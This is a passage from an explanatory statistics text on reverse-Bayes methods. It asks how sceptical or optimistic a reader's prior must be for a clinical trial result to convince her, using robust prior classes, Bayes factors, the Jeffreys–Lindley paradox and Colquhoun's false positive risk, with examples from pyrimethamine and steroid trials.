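An invented example, not from their paper, shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose the estimate is 2 with a standard error of 1, and we know only that a reader's prior has its median at zero, so half of its probability lies on each side. Her posterior probability of no benefit can then be anything between 0 and 100%, so we can't predict what she will conclude. It approaches zero if the positive half of the prior is exactly at 2, which fits the data best, and the negative half is so far away that the data all but rule it out. It approaches 100% if the negative half is just below zero and the positive half is at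 a benefit so large that the data all but rule it out.

Both of those priors are absurd as descriptions of belief. Suppose instead that the prior is symmetric about zero, with a single peak there and no lump of probability at exactly zero. Every prior of this kind is a weighted average of flat priors, each spread evenly from −m to m for some m. If m is tiny, the posterior probability of no benefit is close to 50%, because the effects she considers possible are nearly the same. As m grows, this probability falls towards 2.3%, the value for a completely flat prior. Every prior in the class therefore gives a posterior probability between 2.3% and 50%.

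The flat priors cross the committee's 2.5% cut-off at m = 3.3. By the averaging rule, a reader with a symmetric, single-peaked prior will remain unconvinced if she rules out all effects beyond 3.3 in either direction. She will be convinced if her prior is level from −3.3 to 3.3 and declines only after that. For other symmetric, single-peaked priors, the answer depends on the exact shape.

In this example, by contrast, a normal prior leaves the result unconvincing until its 95% range extends to 9.6 on either side of zero, as the previous section's table showed for a z-value of 2. Its density decreases with distance from zero, and even a gentle slope around the estimate can keep the result unconvincing. The critical prior interval measures scepticism well among people with normal priors, but a reader with another kind of prior can't tell whether to be convinced by comparing its width with that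 of her own prior.

If the reader also gives her quartiles as −1, 0 and 1, the classes of priors allow the following conclusions for the same data. The third row uses strictly single-peaked priors instead of Carlin and Sargent's quasi-unimodal ones.

| What we know about the prior | Lowest posterior probability of no benefit | Highest posterior probability of no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Median at 0 | 0% | 100% |
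| Quartiles at −1, 0 and 1 | 0.7% | 52% |
| The same quartiles, symmetric with a single peak | 4.3% | 50% |
| The same quartiles, mixture of normals centred on 0 | 4.9% | 50% |
| The same quartiles, normal | 4.9% | 4.9% |

If only the quartiles are fixed, some prior shapes give a value below the 2.5% cut-off and others do not. If the prior must also be symmetric with a single peak, the lowest possible value is 4.3%, so no reader with such a prior would stop the trial. This answers the committee's question, although the committee still knows very little about how strongly these readers doubt the benefit.

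The highest value stays near 50% unless the prior has to be normal, because half of a reader's belief can sit almost exactly at zero while the other half spreads over a range so wide that the data hardly support any of it. That prior has the right quartiles and a single peak, and even a mixture of two normals can approximate it as closely as we like. Asking the reader for her 95% range as well removes the problem. If it runs from −2.9 to 2.9, as it does for the normal prior in the last row, the possible values narrow to between 4.5% and 8.9% for symmetric, single-peaked priors, and to between 0.7% and 18% for priors of any shape.

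Chaloner and colleagues asked about the outer range because they suspected that people find the extreme percentiles easier to think about. Several of their experts had started from a 95% interval even when asked for quartiles.

### The cost of convincing every shape

*Robust Bayesian design and analysis of clinical trials via prior partitioning* (Sargent and Carlin, 1996) applies the approach to both planning a trial and interpreting its results. At the planning stage, the natural question is how large the trial must be to convince everyone whose prior belongs to a given class.

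In the invented example, suppose the estimate stays at 2 and readers' priors have quartiles of −1, 0 and 1 and a 95% range of −2.9 to 2.9. No reader with a normal prior would accept the original result, but all such readers would accept it from a trial with 1.3 times as many patients. The trial would need 1.7 times as many patients to convince every reader whose prior is symmetric and single-peaked, and 2.5 times as many to convince every reader, whatever the shape of their prior. A planner who assumes nothing about the prior's shape beyond these quantiles therefore needs nearly twice as many patients as one who assumes it is normal.

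Enlarging the trial to cover priors of every shape seems hard to justify. The priors that require the largest trial put all their probability on a few isolated points, and probably no doctor holds such a view. The single-peaked class is a better compromise, since people do believe that small treatment effects are more likely than large ones. But it excludes the opinion that a drug either does nothing or works very well, which can be sensible for a drug that must reach the brain to have any effect.

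In 2009, Fúquene and colleagues were sceptical of this whole line of work, observing that non-parametric priors, meaning those without a fixed formula, did not appear to have had much impact in practice. They thought that priors with a formula were easier to assess and represented the results of an earlier trial more naturally, and that it was clearer how to extend them to models with several levels, such as patients within hospitals. They preferred a single family with heavy tails, like the Cauchy prior of the previous section.

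These are good reasons for someone who has to choose one prior and report one posterior, but they matter less to a committee that wants to know who would reject its decision. A heavy-tailed prior protects an analyst who has centred her prior in the wrong place, but it doesn't show what a colleague with a differently shaped prior would conclude. Fúquene and colleagues do have a point about convenience, because the critical prior interval can be computed on a pocket calculator, whereas the limits of a non-parametric class usually require a new numerical search for each set of quantiles.

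A simpler class starts from one reasonable prior and lets a small share of its probability go anywhere. Statisticians call this contamination. In the invented example, if 10% of the probability in the normal prior with quartiles −1, 0 and 1 can move freely, the posterior probability of no benefit lies between 3.5% and 9.4%, compared with 4.9% for the normal prior alone. The analyst only has to specify the prior and the share that can move, which reflects how much she distrusts that prior.

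Later statisticians have also built classes of priors into stopping rules. Brutti, De Santis and Gubbiotti (2011), in *A Robust Bayesian Stopping Rule for monitoring Sequential Trials*, start from a rule based on the posterior probability that an effect exceeds the smallest benefit doctors would care about, then replace its single prior with a class. They were surprised to find that the average number of patients was in some cases still smaller than in a trial of fixed size, even though a rule that must hold for more than one prior would be expected to make trials longer. Being able to stop early can reduce the number of patients by more than the additional priors increase it.

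### What happened to the experts' priors

The pyrimethamine trial ended in April 1992, after a median follow-up of only eight months. Encephalitis was so rare that continuing was very unlikely to produce a significant difference. Chaloner and colleagues report the following counts.

| | Pyrimethamine (264 patients) | Placebo (132 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Encephalitis | 12 (4.5%) | 4 (3.0%) |
| Deaths | 46 (17%) | 13 (10%) |

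None of the five experts had predicted such a low rate of encephalitis. Their guesses were for two years, so the comparison is not exact, but even three times the observed placebo rate would be only half the lowest guess. Chaloner and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to other medicine. All the patients were taking something to prevent a type of pneumonia, and many switched during the trial to Bactrim, which seems to prevent encephalitis too. The experts had based their guesses on an older standard of care that was already going out of use.

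All five had also put a high probability on a large benefit from pyrimethamine. Chaloner and colleagues write that "they were wrong", since encephalitis was slightly more common with the drug than without it. The trial's data don't establish that for encephalitis. If we treat the counts as simple proportions, the risk with pyrimethamine was 1.5 times the risk with placebo, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 4.6. This interval just includes the halving of risk that the planners hoped for.

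Running the theorem backwards shows more clearly how weak the evidence is. Suppose an optimist has a normal prior for the logarithm of the risk ratio, centred on a halving of the risk. After seeing these counts, she will still think a benefit more likely than not if her prior probability of harm was below about one in six. Someone could therefore keep believing in pyrimethamine without being dogmatic, because 16 cases of encephalitis are too few to overturn even a moderately confident opinion.

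In 1996, French and American research groups reported a second trial, which gave stronger evidence against the experts. *Pyrimethamine for primary prophylaxis of toxoplasmic encephalitis* covers 554 patients, who took either twice the dose or a placebo. After one year, 12% of the pyrimethamine group and 13% of the placebo group had developed encephalitis. The relative risk was 0.9, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.4, which excludes a halving of the risk.

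The comparison of 12% with 13% is the relevant test of the experts' predictions, because Chaloner and colleagues had asked them to picture a large group of patients, including those who would stop or switch treatment. The higher dose and different patients still leave some room for argument. Defenders of the experts could also cite the patients in the same trial who were actually taking their assigned treatment, among whom encephalitis occurred in 4% with pyrimethamine and 12% with placebo. This difference may mean that the drug works when people take it, or that patients who could tolerate the drug were healthier to begin with, since this comparison no longer has the protection of random assignment.

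The five panel members had different jobs, and their estimates of how common the disease would be varied fourfold, but they all expected the drug to work. A committee that checked a required prior against this panel would have judged an optimistic prior entirely plausible and a sceptical one eccentric. If experts hold a prior, researchers have to address that opinion for their finding to change practice. The fact that experts hold it is much weaker evidence that it is correct, especially here, where a computerised literature search had found almost nothing for them to base it on.

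Even the class of all possible priors for pyrimethamine's effect on encephalitis would not have alerted the committee to the excess deaths, because none of those priors concerned deaths from other causes. The planners had assumed that pyrimethamine would not affect such deaths, and four of the five experts gave priors for encephalitis alone. In the trial's final analysis, the risk of death with pyrimethamine was 2.5 times the risk with placebo, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.8. The second trial did not confirm the harm, since 85% of its pyrimethamine group and 80% of its placebo group survived the first year. But in 1992, the excess deaths were the most alarming result the committee had.

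## What changes when the cut-off is a Bayes factor?

After the second pyrimethamine trial, a reader might have wanted to know whether the data favoured "no effect" on encephalitis. A credible interval can't show this, because it would also include zero if the trial were too small to be informative. A normal prior also gives zero probability to an effect of exactly zero, and no data can raise that probability.

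A Bayes factor can be evidence for the null hypothesis as well as against it. Suppose an optimist expected pyrimethamine to halve the risk of encephalitis and thought there was only a one in 40 chance that it was harmful. The second trial's result was roughly five times as probable if the drug had no effect as under her prior. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, call this "evidence of absence", as opposed to the "absence of evidence" that a Bayes factor near 1 indicates. Held and colleagues consider Bayes factors the more principled tool for testing hypotheses, partly because they can support the null.

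Carlin and Louis combined Bayes factors with reverse-Bayes reasoning in 1996, but the combination went unused for more than two decades. Pawel and Held (2021) revived it in *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* by replacing the credible interval in Matthews's method with a Bayes factor. They were mainly interested in replication studies, but their first step needs only the original study.

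### How the Bayes factor depends on the width of the prior

Under H0 the effect is exactly zero, and under H1 it comes from a sceptical prior with variance τ² = gσ². If H0 is true, the estimate varies around zero with variance σ². If H1 is true, the size of the effect is also uncertain, so the variance is (1 + g)σ². Dividing the height of the first normal curve at the observed estimate by the height of the second gives

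BF01 = √(1 + g) × exp(−(g/(1 + g)) × z²/2)

The square root penalizes H1 for spreading its predictions over a wider range, and this penalty can grow without limit. The exponential term favors H1 for allowing estimates far from zero, but only up to a point, because the term never falls below exp(−z²/2).

When g is 0, the two hypotheses are identical and BF01 is 1. As g grows, the logarithm of BF01 has the slope

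(1 + g − z²) / (2(1 + g)²)

If |z| is above 1, BF01 falls until g reaches z² − 1 and then rises without limit. At the minimum, σ² + τ² equals the square of the estimate, so H1 predicts estimates of about the size that the study found. If |z| is 1 or less, BF01 always rises with g, so no prior of this kind can make the data evidence against the null.

For RECOVERY, z² is about 13.6, and the curve runs as follows.

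| g | Middle 95% of the prior under H1 (odds ratios) | BF01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 to 1.09 | 1/1.8 |
| 0.59 | 0.80 to 1.24 | 1/10 |
| 12.6 | 0.37 to 2.7 | 1/149 |
| 1,000 | 1/7,800 to 7,800 | 1/28 |
| 8,190 | about 1/140 billion to 140 billion | 1/10 |
| 820,000 | about 10^−112 to 10^112 | 1 |

The lowest value, 1/149, is the minimum Bayes factor for this class of priors. Its formula is |z| × exp(−(z² − 1)/2) when |z| is above 1. Some statisticians report only this number so that they don't have to choose a prior. Held and colleagues object that the prior behind the minimum may be unrealistic. For RECOVERY that prior is not outlandish, but its width comes from the trial's own result. Reporting only the minimum therefore always presents the strongest evidence against the null that this class of priors allows.

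### Solving for the required width

In the reverse direction, the reader sets BF01 equal to a cut-off γ and solves for g. A common choice is γ = 1/10, where the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who developed the Bayes factor in the 1930s, put the start of strong evidence. The unknown g appears both inside and outside the exponential, so ordinary algebra can't isolate it. Pawel and Held get around this by rearranging the equation. Squaring both sides, collecting the terms that contain g and multiplying by −z² gives

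−(z²/γ²) × exp(−z²) = −(z²/(1 + g)) × exp(−z²/(1 + g))

With q = −z²/(1 + g), the right-hand side is simply q × exp(q). The left-hand side contains only known numbers. The problem is now to find the number q that, multiplied by its own exponential, gives a known result. Mathematicians have a name for the function that does this, the Lambert W function, and most statistical software can compute it. So

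q = W(−(z²/γ²) × exp(−z²)) and g = −z²/q − 1

The Lambert W function also explains the number of solutions. As q goes from zero towards minus infinity, q × exp(q) falls from 0 to −1/e (about −0.37) at q = −1, then rises back towards 0. Every value strictly between −1/e and 0 therefore comes from two values of q. The branch with q below −1 gives the narrower prior, with g less than z² − 1, and the other branch gives the wider one. There is no solution for a value below −1/e, which occurs exactly when γ is smaller than the minimum Bayes factor. When |z| is below 1, the formula can also return a negative g, which has to be rejected because a variance can't be negative.

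For RECOVERY at γ = 1/10, the known number is −0.00166. The two values of q are about −8.5 and −0.00166, which give g = 0.59 and g = 8,190. The table below gives the solutions for other z-values, next to the g that the interval method requires at α = 0.05.

| z-value | p-value | g, interval method | Minimum BF01 | Narrower g at γ = 1/10 | Wider g at γ = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.046 | 24 | 1/2.2 | none | none |
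| 2.5 | 0.012 | 1.6 | 1/5.5 | none | none |
| 3.0 | 0.003 | 0.74 | 1/18 | 1.6 | 70 |
| 4.0 | 0.00006 | 0.32 | 1/450 | 0.45 | 89,000 |
| 5.0 | 0.0000006 | 0.18 | 1/33,000 | 0.24 | 720 million |

"None" means that the data never reach ten to one against the null, whatever width a reader chooses for her zero-centred normal prior, so the finding needs no challenge. At this cut-off, a finding can convince any such reader only if its p-value is below about 0.006. At a z-value of 3, relaxing γ from 1/10 to 1/3 lowers the narrower g from 1.6 to 0.4, so a sceptic needs a prior concentrated much more tightly around zero to still doubt the result.

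### Scepticism and ignorance

Two very different priors leave RECOVERY at a Bayes factor of 1/10. A reader whose prior has g = 0.59 thinks any effect of steroids is probably small, with an odds ratio between 0.80 and 1.24. A reader whose prior has g = 8,190 thinks there is an even chance that steroids multiply or divide the odds of death by more than 6,000, which nobody believes about any drug.

Like the interval sceptic's prior, each of these priors carries as much information as an imaginary earlier study that found no effect. Pawel and Held put the size of that study at 1/g times the original, which is about 1.7 times the size of RECOVERY for g = 0.59 and about an eighth of one patient for g = 8,190. They conclude that the wider prior expresses ignorance rather than scepticism, and their method keeps only the narrower one. The wider prior also gets wider as the finding gets stronger, which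 is the wrong direction for a measure of doubt.

The rule is safe for RECOVERY but less safe for weaker findings. At a z-value of 3, the wider prior has a standard deviation of 8.4 standard errors, or 2.8 times the estimate. Someone could hold that prior in a field where effects three times as large are routine. They would doubt the finding because it is small for a real effect, which is a reasonable objection and different from thinking that all effects are small. I would therefore expect an analyst to look at the wider solution before discarding it.

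The narrower solution is close to the interval sceptic's prior, which had g = 0.39 and ran from 0.84 to 1.19, but the two sceptics hold different beliefs. The interval sceptic's prior is her entire opinion about steroids, which she combines with the data. The Bayes factor sceptic also thinks steroids may do exactly nothing, and her prior covers only the effects she would expect if they do something. The Bayes factor does not depend on how probable she thinks it is that they do nothing.

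She can therefore remain unconvinced even when her credible interval excludes zero effect. If she assumes that steroids have some effect, updating her prior with RECOVERY gives an odds ratio of 0.82, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 0.97. This meets the interval standard, but she is still unconvinced because the data were only ten times as probable under H1 as under H0, and she wanted a higher ratio. The interval sceptic's prior, used as H1, gives a Bayes factor of 1/5.7.

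The two sceptics also differ when the prior becomes extremely narrow. The interval sceptic becomes more and more certain that the effect is negligible. For the Bayes factor sceptic, H1 becomes almost the same hypothesis as H0, so her Bayes factor stays near 1 in any study of ordinary size and she has no evidence for either hypothesis.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The rise of the Bayes factor at large g is one form of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Since g is τ²/σ², it grows when a reader widens her prior or when a larger study makes σ smaller. Both changes are the same movement to the right on the curve, but *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) treats them as two lessons, one about the gap between Bayesian and conventional tests and the other about very vague priors.

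When g is large, BF01 is close to √g × exp(−z²/2), so at a fixed z-value it grows with the square root of the sample size. Suppose a researcher measures a mean, and her prior for it under H1 has the same standard deviation as a single observation. A result with z = 1.96 is just significant at any sample size, but with about 16,800 observations BF01 is 19, so a reader who began at even odds now gives the null a probability of 95%. Dennis Lindley described this kind of conflict between a significance test and a Bayesian analysis in 1957.

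The size of the estimate helps explain the clash. With 16,800 observations, a z-value of 1.96 corresponds to an effect of 0.015 standard deviations. The prior under H1 gave only a 1.2% probability to effects that close to zero in either direction, so the observed result would be surprising if H1 were true. Wagenmakers and Ly show that Jeffreys had argued repeatedly since 1935 that it is a mistake to use the same cut-off, in standard errors, for every sample size. They also show that the paradox appears whenever the sceptic's prior is more concentrated around zero than the proponent's, even if the null is not exactly zero.

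The other way to get a large g is to keep the data fixed and widen the prior, and *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) restates the paradox this way. A wider prior puts more of its probability on enormous effects that the data rule out and less on effects near the estimate. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Villa and Walker, 2015) explains that a Bayesian with an infinitely wide prior selects the null regardless of the data.

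Widening the prior can only make a significant finding more convincing under the interval method, but with a Bayes factor the finding convinces only readers whose priors have widths between two limits. A reader who picks a vague prior to be neutral may be neutral about the size of an effect, but her choice makes the test favour the null.

### The flip point

Setting γ = 1 asks where the evidence changes direction. The narrower solution is then g = 0, which is of no interest because the two hypotheses coincide. Only the wider solution is left. In *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, a preprint from November 2025, the statistician Miodrag Lovric calls it the flip point. Writing k for g and taking logarithms of BF01 = 1 gives

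(1 + k) × ln(1 + k) = z²k

He proves that this equation has exactly one positive solution whenever |z| is above 1, which includes every result significant at the 5% level. The Bayes factor favours H1 below the flip point and H0 above it.

In the example from the first section, z is 2, n is 50 and the observations have a standard deviation of 1. The flip point is k = 49.4, or a prior standard deviation of 0.99. Prior standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.5 give BF01 values of 0.83 and 1.47. Other shapes of prior behave similarly. With a Cauchy prior, BF01 is about 0.9 at a scale of 0.6, almost exactly 1 at 0.707 (the default in popular software), and about 1.3 at a scale of 1.

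The range is wider in a study of 5,000 observations with z = 1.96, where the flip point is at a prior standard deviation of about 0.09. BF01 is 0.62 with a prior standard deviation of 0.05 and 20.7 with a standard deviation of 2, a 33-fold difference.

Lovric presents this as a conflict within Bayesian inference. He argues that everyone computes the same p-value from the same data, but two Bayesians can disagree about which hypothesis the data support. He concludes that Bayes factors may be less suitable as default measures of evidence than their advocates suppose. His result also responds to Robert (2015), who complained in *The expected demise of the Bayes factor* that the scale of Jeffreys's Cauchy prior "has no particular reason to be set to 1" and asked to see how much the choice mattered.

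The mathematics is right, but the example is weaker than the word "paradox" suggests. At even prior odds, a BF01 of 0.83 gives the null a probability of 45%, and one of 1.47 gives it 60%. Both analysts should conclude that the study settled very little. Their priors would have to differ far more in width for the same data to give strong evidence in both directions. For wide priors, BF01 is nearly proportional to the prior's standard deviation, so moving from 1/10 to 10 requires a prior about a hundred times as wide.

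Much depends on whether the two analysts are testing the same hypothesis. Lovric says they are, since both compare "zero" with "not zero". Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, hold that the prior is part of the hypothesis, so analysts with different priors are testing different hypotheses and should get different answers. In the study of 5,000, someone with a prior of 2 predicted effects of around two standard deviations, but the study found 0.028. Her hypothesis did badly because its prediction was far off, which is not a failure of the Bayes factor. This defence works for analysts who chose their priors for a reason, but it does little for those who accepted the software's default, because they may have tested a hypothesis that nobody holds.

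*Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, adds that sensitivity to the prior is what makes Bayes factors coherent, meaning that an analyst gets the same answer whether she takes the data all at once or in batches. To see this in Lovric's example, split the 50 observations into two halves with the same average, and start with a prior standard deviation of 1. The first half gives a BF01 of 1.95, in favour of the null. After the analyst updates her prior under H1, it is narrow and centred near the estimate, and the second half gives a BF01 of 0.52, in favour of H1. The product is 1.005, the same as the BF01 from all 50 observations together. The two halves favour different hypotheses because H1's predictions were vague for the first and sharp for the second. If a measure ignored this change, its results for the two halves could not consistently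 combine to match its result for the full data.

*Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference* (Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence on how often real priors fall on opposite sides of the flip point. The researchers interviewed six psychologists about the effects they would expect in their fields, then recomputed the Bayes factors for 855 t-tests and 855 correlations from published research, using each expert's prior and a default one. For most pairs of priors, the Bayes factors favoured the same hypothesis in over 90% of tests. The pair that agreed least did so in 77.5% of the correlations, because one expert expected effects much closer to zero than the others did. No two priors gave strong evidence for opposite hypotheses in the same test.

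That is reassuring about the direction of the evidence, but less so about its strength. With a cut-off of ten to one, the pair with the lowest agreement agreed on whether the evidence was strong in only 47% of the correlations. The design probably also understates the disagreement in real disputes, because all six experts worked at the University of Amsterdam and the interviewers asked them to assume a small-to-medium effect in a known direction, which Lovric's sceptics and enthusiasts would not both accept.

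The reverse-Bayes reply to Lovric is to report the flip point itself. It depends only on the data and the family of priors, so analysts who disagree about the width will still compute the same number, just as they would with a p-value. In his first example, they can then argue about whether real effects in the field typically have a standard deviation above or below 0.99. If nobody can say, the data are ambiguous, and reporting any single Bayes factor would have hidden that. For RECOVERY, the flip point corresponds to the last row of the first table, with odds ratios of up to 10^112. That prior is too implausible for opponents of steroids to use, so the reversal has no practical importance for this trial.

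Lovric's criticism therefore seems right about default Bayes factors reported alone, but it does not seem to be a good reason to give up Bayes factors. It also shows that γ = 1 is a poor cut-off for most purposes, because near the flip point the evidence is very weak and a small change in the prior reverses its direction. An analyst who uses 1/10 or 1/3 can report the whole range of prior widths over which the finding is convincing. For RECOVERY with a cut-off of 1/10, the finding is convincing for prior standard deviations from 0.11 to 13 on the log odds ratio scale.

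Complex models have no formula for BF01, and computing it separately for each prior width could take days. Bartoš and colleagues instead treat the width as another unknown, give it a uniform prior over the range of interest and fit the model once. The posterior density at each width is then proportional to the Bayes factor in favour of H1 at that width. Computing one Bayes factor in the usual way sets the scale of the whole curve, and the analyst can then read off where it crosses her cut-off.

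### Findings that no prior can rescue

An advocate who wants to rescue a non-significant result has less room with a Bayes factor than with an interval. Matthews's advocacy prior always exists if the estimate is in the claimed direction, because the advocate combines her prior with the data, and a strong enough prior can outweigh them. A Bayes factor only measures how well a prior predicted the data, and there is a limit to how good a prediction can be. The best possible alternative puts all its probability on the observed estimate itself. For this alternative

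BF01 = exp(−z²/2)

and no prior of any shape or centre can make BF01 smaller. For REMAP-CAP, where z is about −1.05, the bound is 1/1.7. Even someone who had guessed the trial's result exactly could claim less than two-to-one evidence against the null, which Jeffreys would have considered barely worth mentioning. With zero-centred normal priors, BF01 for this trial never falls below 0.997.

The contrast is sharpest for the advocate of the interval method, whose interval for REMAP-CAP just excluded zero both before and after the trial. With her prior as H1, BF01 is 1.8, so the trial is slight evidence for no effect over her prior. This happens with every advocacy prior of Matthews's kind, because the trial narrows the distribution but leaves zero 1.96 standard deviations from its centre, which raises the density at zero.

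At γ = 1/10, the bound also means that no prior can make a finding convincing if its p-value is above about 0.03. A result with p = 0.05, for example, can count at most 6.8 to one against the null. If the p-value is between about 0.006 and 0.03, a finding can reach ten to one under a prior that favours effects near the estimate, but not under a normal prior centred on zero.

When rescue is possible, the advocate's normal prior again has an unknown mean μ as well as an unknown standard deviation τ, and the Bayes factor is

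BF01 = √(1 + τ²/σ²) × exp(−½[z² − (θ̂ − μ)²/(σ² + τ²)])

Like Matthews, Held and colleagues fix the ratio of τ to |μ|. They set it to 1/√(−2 ln γ), so that the prior carries as much weight as data whose smallest possible Bayes factor is γ. At γ = 1/3, the ratio is 0.67.

Their example is CAPE COVID, another steroid trial, in which 11 of 75 patients on steroids died, compared with 20 of 73 without them (p = 0.06). No zero-centred normal prior brings BF01 down to 1/3, but an advocacy prior with mean −0.29 and standard deviation 0.2 does. This prior corresponds to odds ratios mostly between 0.55 and 1, so an advocate could defend it with outside evidence of moderate benefits. Again, a second prior also reaches 1/3, but it is centred on an odds ratio of about 0.37 and is more than three times as wide. Held and colleagues recommend the one closer to zero because it is more conservative. No advocacy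 prior could meet a stricter cut-off of 1/10, because BF01 cannot fall below about 1/5.8 for this trial.

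## How probable must "no effect" have been beforehand?

Someone who was almost certain that a treatment has no effect can accept a Bayes factor of ten to one against the null hypothesis and still believe the null. The reverse-Bayes calculation can therefore solve for the prior probability of no effect, Pr(H0), instead of the spread of effect sizes.

The cut-off is now a false positive risk (FPR), the posterior probability that there is no effect, given the observed p-value. The usual choice is 5%, and many researchers assume that p = 0.05 guarantees an FPR of 5%. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, lists the belief that a test result gives the probability that the null hypothesis is true among the most common misunderstandings, even among people with statistical training.

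In odds form, Bayes's theorem gives

FPR / (1 − FPR) = BF01 × Pr(H0) / Pr(H1)

Since Pr(H1) is 1 − Pr(H0), solving for the prior gives

Pr(H0) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − FPR)/FPR) × BF01)

For a false positive risk (FPR) of 5%, (1 − FPR)/FPR is 19. The sceptic whose prior had g = 0.59 got a Bayes factor of 1/10 from RECOVERY, so her risk is 5% if her prior probability of "no effect" was 1/(1 + 19/10), or 34%. If she gave "no effect" a higher probability than that before the trial, her risk is still above 5%.

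The Bayes factor in this formula depends on the prior under H1, so Held and colleagues use the minimum Bayes factor instead. A smaller BF01 makes Pr(H0) larger, so the result is an upper bound on Pr(H0). Anyone who gave the null a higher probability than this bound has a risk above 5%, whichever prior in the class they use for the effect.

### What a p-value of 0.05 allows

One minimum Bayes factor needs only the p-value. If there is no effect, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so their density is 1 everywhere. If there is an effect, small p-values are more common. A simple curve with this property is ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values pile up more p-values near zero. BF01 is 1 divided by the height of this curve at the observed p. The choice of ξ that favours the alternative most is −1/ln p, and substituting it gives

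minimum BF01 = −e × p × ln p

for p below 1/e, or about 0.37. At p = 0.05 this is 0.407, and the bound on the prior is 1/(1 + 19 × 0.407), or 11%. To get a 5% risk from a p-value of 0.05, a reader must have been at least 89% sure of an effect before the study.

Other calibrations give other bounds, because they allow the alternative hypothesis more or less freedom to fit the data.

| Calibration | What the alternative may be | Highest Pr(H0) at p = 0.05 | Highest Pr(H0) at p = 0.005 |
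|---|---|---|---|
| z-test, local | a normal prior centred on zero, of any width | 10% | 37% |
| −e p log p | any symmetric, single-peaked prior centred on zero | 11% | 42% |
| z-test, simple | one exact effect size, equally likely in either direction | 15% | 57% |
| −e q log q, with q = 1 − p | one exact effect size in a known direction | 28% | 80% |

The first two rows describe people who think small effects are more likely than large ones. The third describes someone who predicted the exact size of the estimate but not its direction, and the fourth someone who predicted both. Hardly anyone makes such predictions, so the last two rows are best read as the most an advocate could ask for. The fourth is slightly too generous even by that standard, because the previous section's limit for priors of any shape, exp(−z²/2), gives 26% at p = 0.05.

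At p = 0.05, all four calibrations rule out a 5% risk for a reader who began at even odds. At p = 0.005, the answer depends on the calibration. *A nomogram for P values* (Held, 2010) provides a chart that converts a prior probability and a p-value into a minimum posterior probability. A reader can also use the chart in reverse to find the required prior.

For RECOVERY, with p = 0.0002, the −e p log p bound is 92%. Held and colleagues infer from such high bounds that the trial's false positive risk can safely be taken as about 5% or lower, but an upper bound can't establish that. A reader who gave "no effect" a prior probability of 50% is far below the bound, yet if she expects the small effects that gave a Bayes factor of 1/10, her risk is 1/11, or 9%. A prior above the bound is enough to make the finding unconvincing, but a reader whose prior is below it must also say what effects she expected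 before she can tell whether the finding is convincing.

### Colquhoun's proposal

In *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, David Colquhoun (2017) proposed that researchers publish the required prior with every p-value. He wanted to replace the words "significant" and "non-significant" with a number that readers could argue about.

He specifies the alternative instead of searching for the most favourable one. In his standard case, an experimenter compares two groups of 16, and any true difference equals the standard deviation of individual responses. If the difference is real, the experiment has a 78% chance of reaching p < 0.05 (its power). At p = 0.05, the curve of possible test results has a height of 0.290 if the effect is real and 0.0526 if it is not. He doubles the second number because a two-sided p-value could have come from either tail. The likelihood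 ratio is therefore 0.290/0.1052, or 2.76 in favour of a real effect, much weaker than the 19 to 1 that people tend to infer from p = 0.05.

Colquhoun states the required prior as the probability of a real effect, which is 87% in this case. The table instead shows the probability of no effect, which is 100% minus his figure.

| p-value | Likelihood ratio for a real effect | Pr(H0) required for a 5% risk | Risk if Pr(H0) was 50% | Risk if Pr(H0) was 90% |
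|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 13% | 27% | 76% |
| 0.025 | 6.1 | 24% | 14% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 15 | 45% | 6.1% | 37% |
| 0.005 | 29 | 60% | 3.4% | 24% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 84% | 1.0% | 8.2% |

David Colquhoun considers it unreasonable to assume more than a 50% chance of a real effect without hard evidence. At 50%, limiting the risk that a positive result is false to 5% requires a p-value of 0.0079 or less. If only one in ten such hypotheses is true, as he thinks might be the case for candidate drugs, the p-value must be 0.00045 or less. These figures assume a single unbiased experiment, so selective reporting would make the real risks higher.

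One of Colquhoun's examples is a study in *Science* that concluded that electromagnetic stimulation of the brain improved memory, with p = 0.043. Assuming adequate power, the experimenters would need to have been 85% sure of the effect beforehand for the false positive risk to be 5%. In *The False Positive Risk* (2018), Colquhoun repeated the calculation with the study's own effect size and got 81%. He called the result "no more than suggestive", and that judgment holds for either figure.

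His other example works less well because it starts from the wrong p-value. It uses the data on two sleeping drugs with which W. S. Gosset, writing as "Student", introduced the t-test in 1908. Colquhoun treats the data as two separate groups of ten and gets p = 0.079, which would require an 88% prior probability that the drugs differ. But the same ten patients took both drugs, and Student's patient-by-patient comparison gives p = 0.003. Under the −e p log p calibration, this correction raises the highest prior for "no difference" from 9% to 54%.

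In 2017 Colquhoun thought the reverse calculation was the best way to report the strength of a p-value, but by 2019, in *A response to critiques*, he preferred the false positive risk at even prior odds, which he calls FPR50. He worried that users find prior probabilities hard to grasp and that 5% would become a new cutoff. Both numbers are conversions of the same likelihood ratio, so they carry the same information. But FPR50 hides the prior again, and a reader who thinks 50% is wrong for the hypothesis has to undo the conversion before she can object.

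### If the p-value were the risk

In 2013 Held used the same algebra on the common belief that the false positive risk equals the p-value, whatever the p-value is. Setting FPR = p in the formula gives

Pr(H0) ≤ 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × minimum BF01)

Held and colleagues find that, with the simple z-test calibration, the prior probability of no effect can be at most 15.2% for any p-value below 0.05, and at most 11.4% for any below 0.005. Even the calibration most favorable to the belief, −e q log q, raises the limit to only about 27%.

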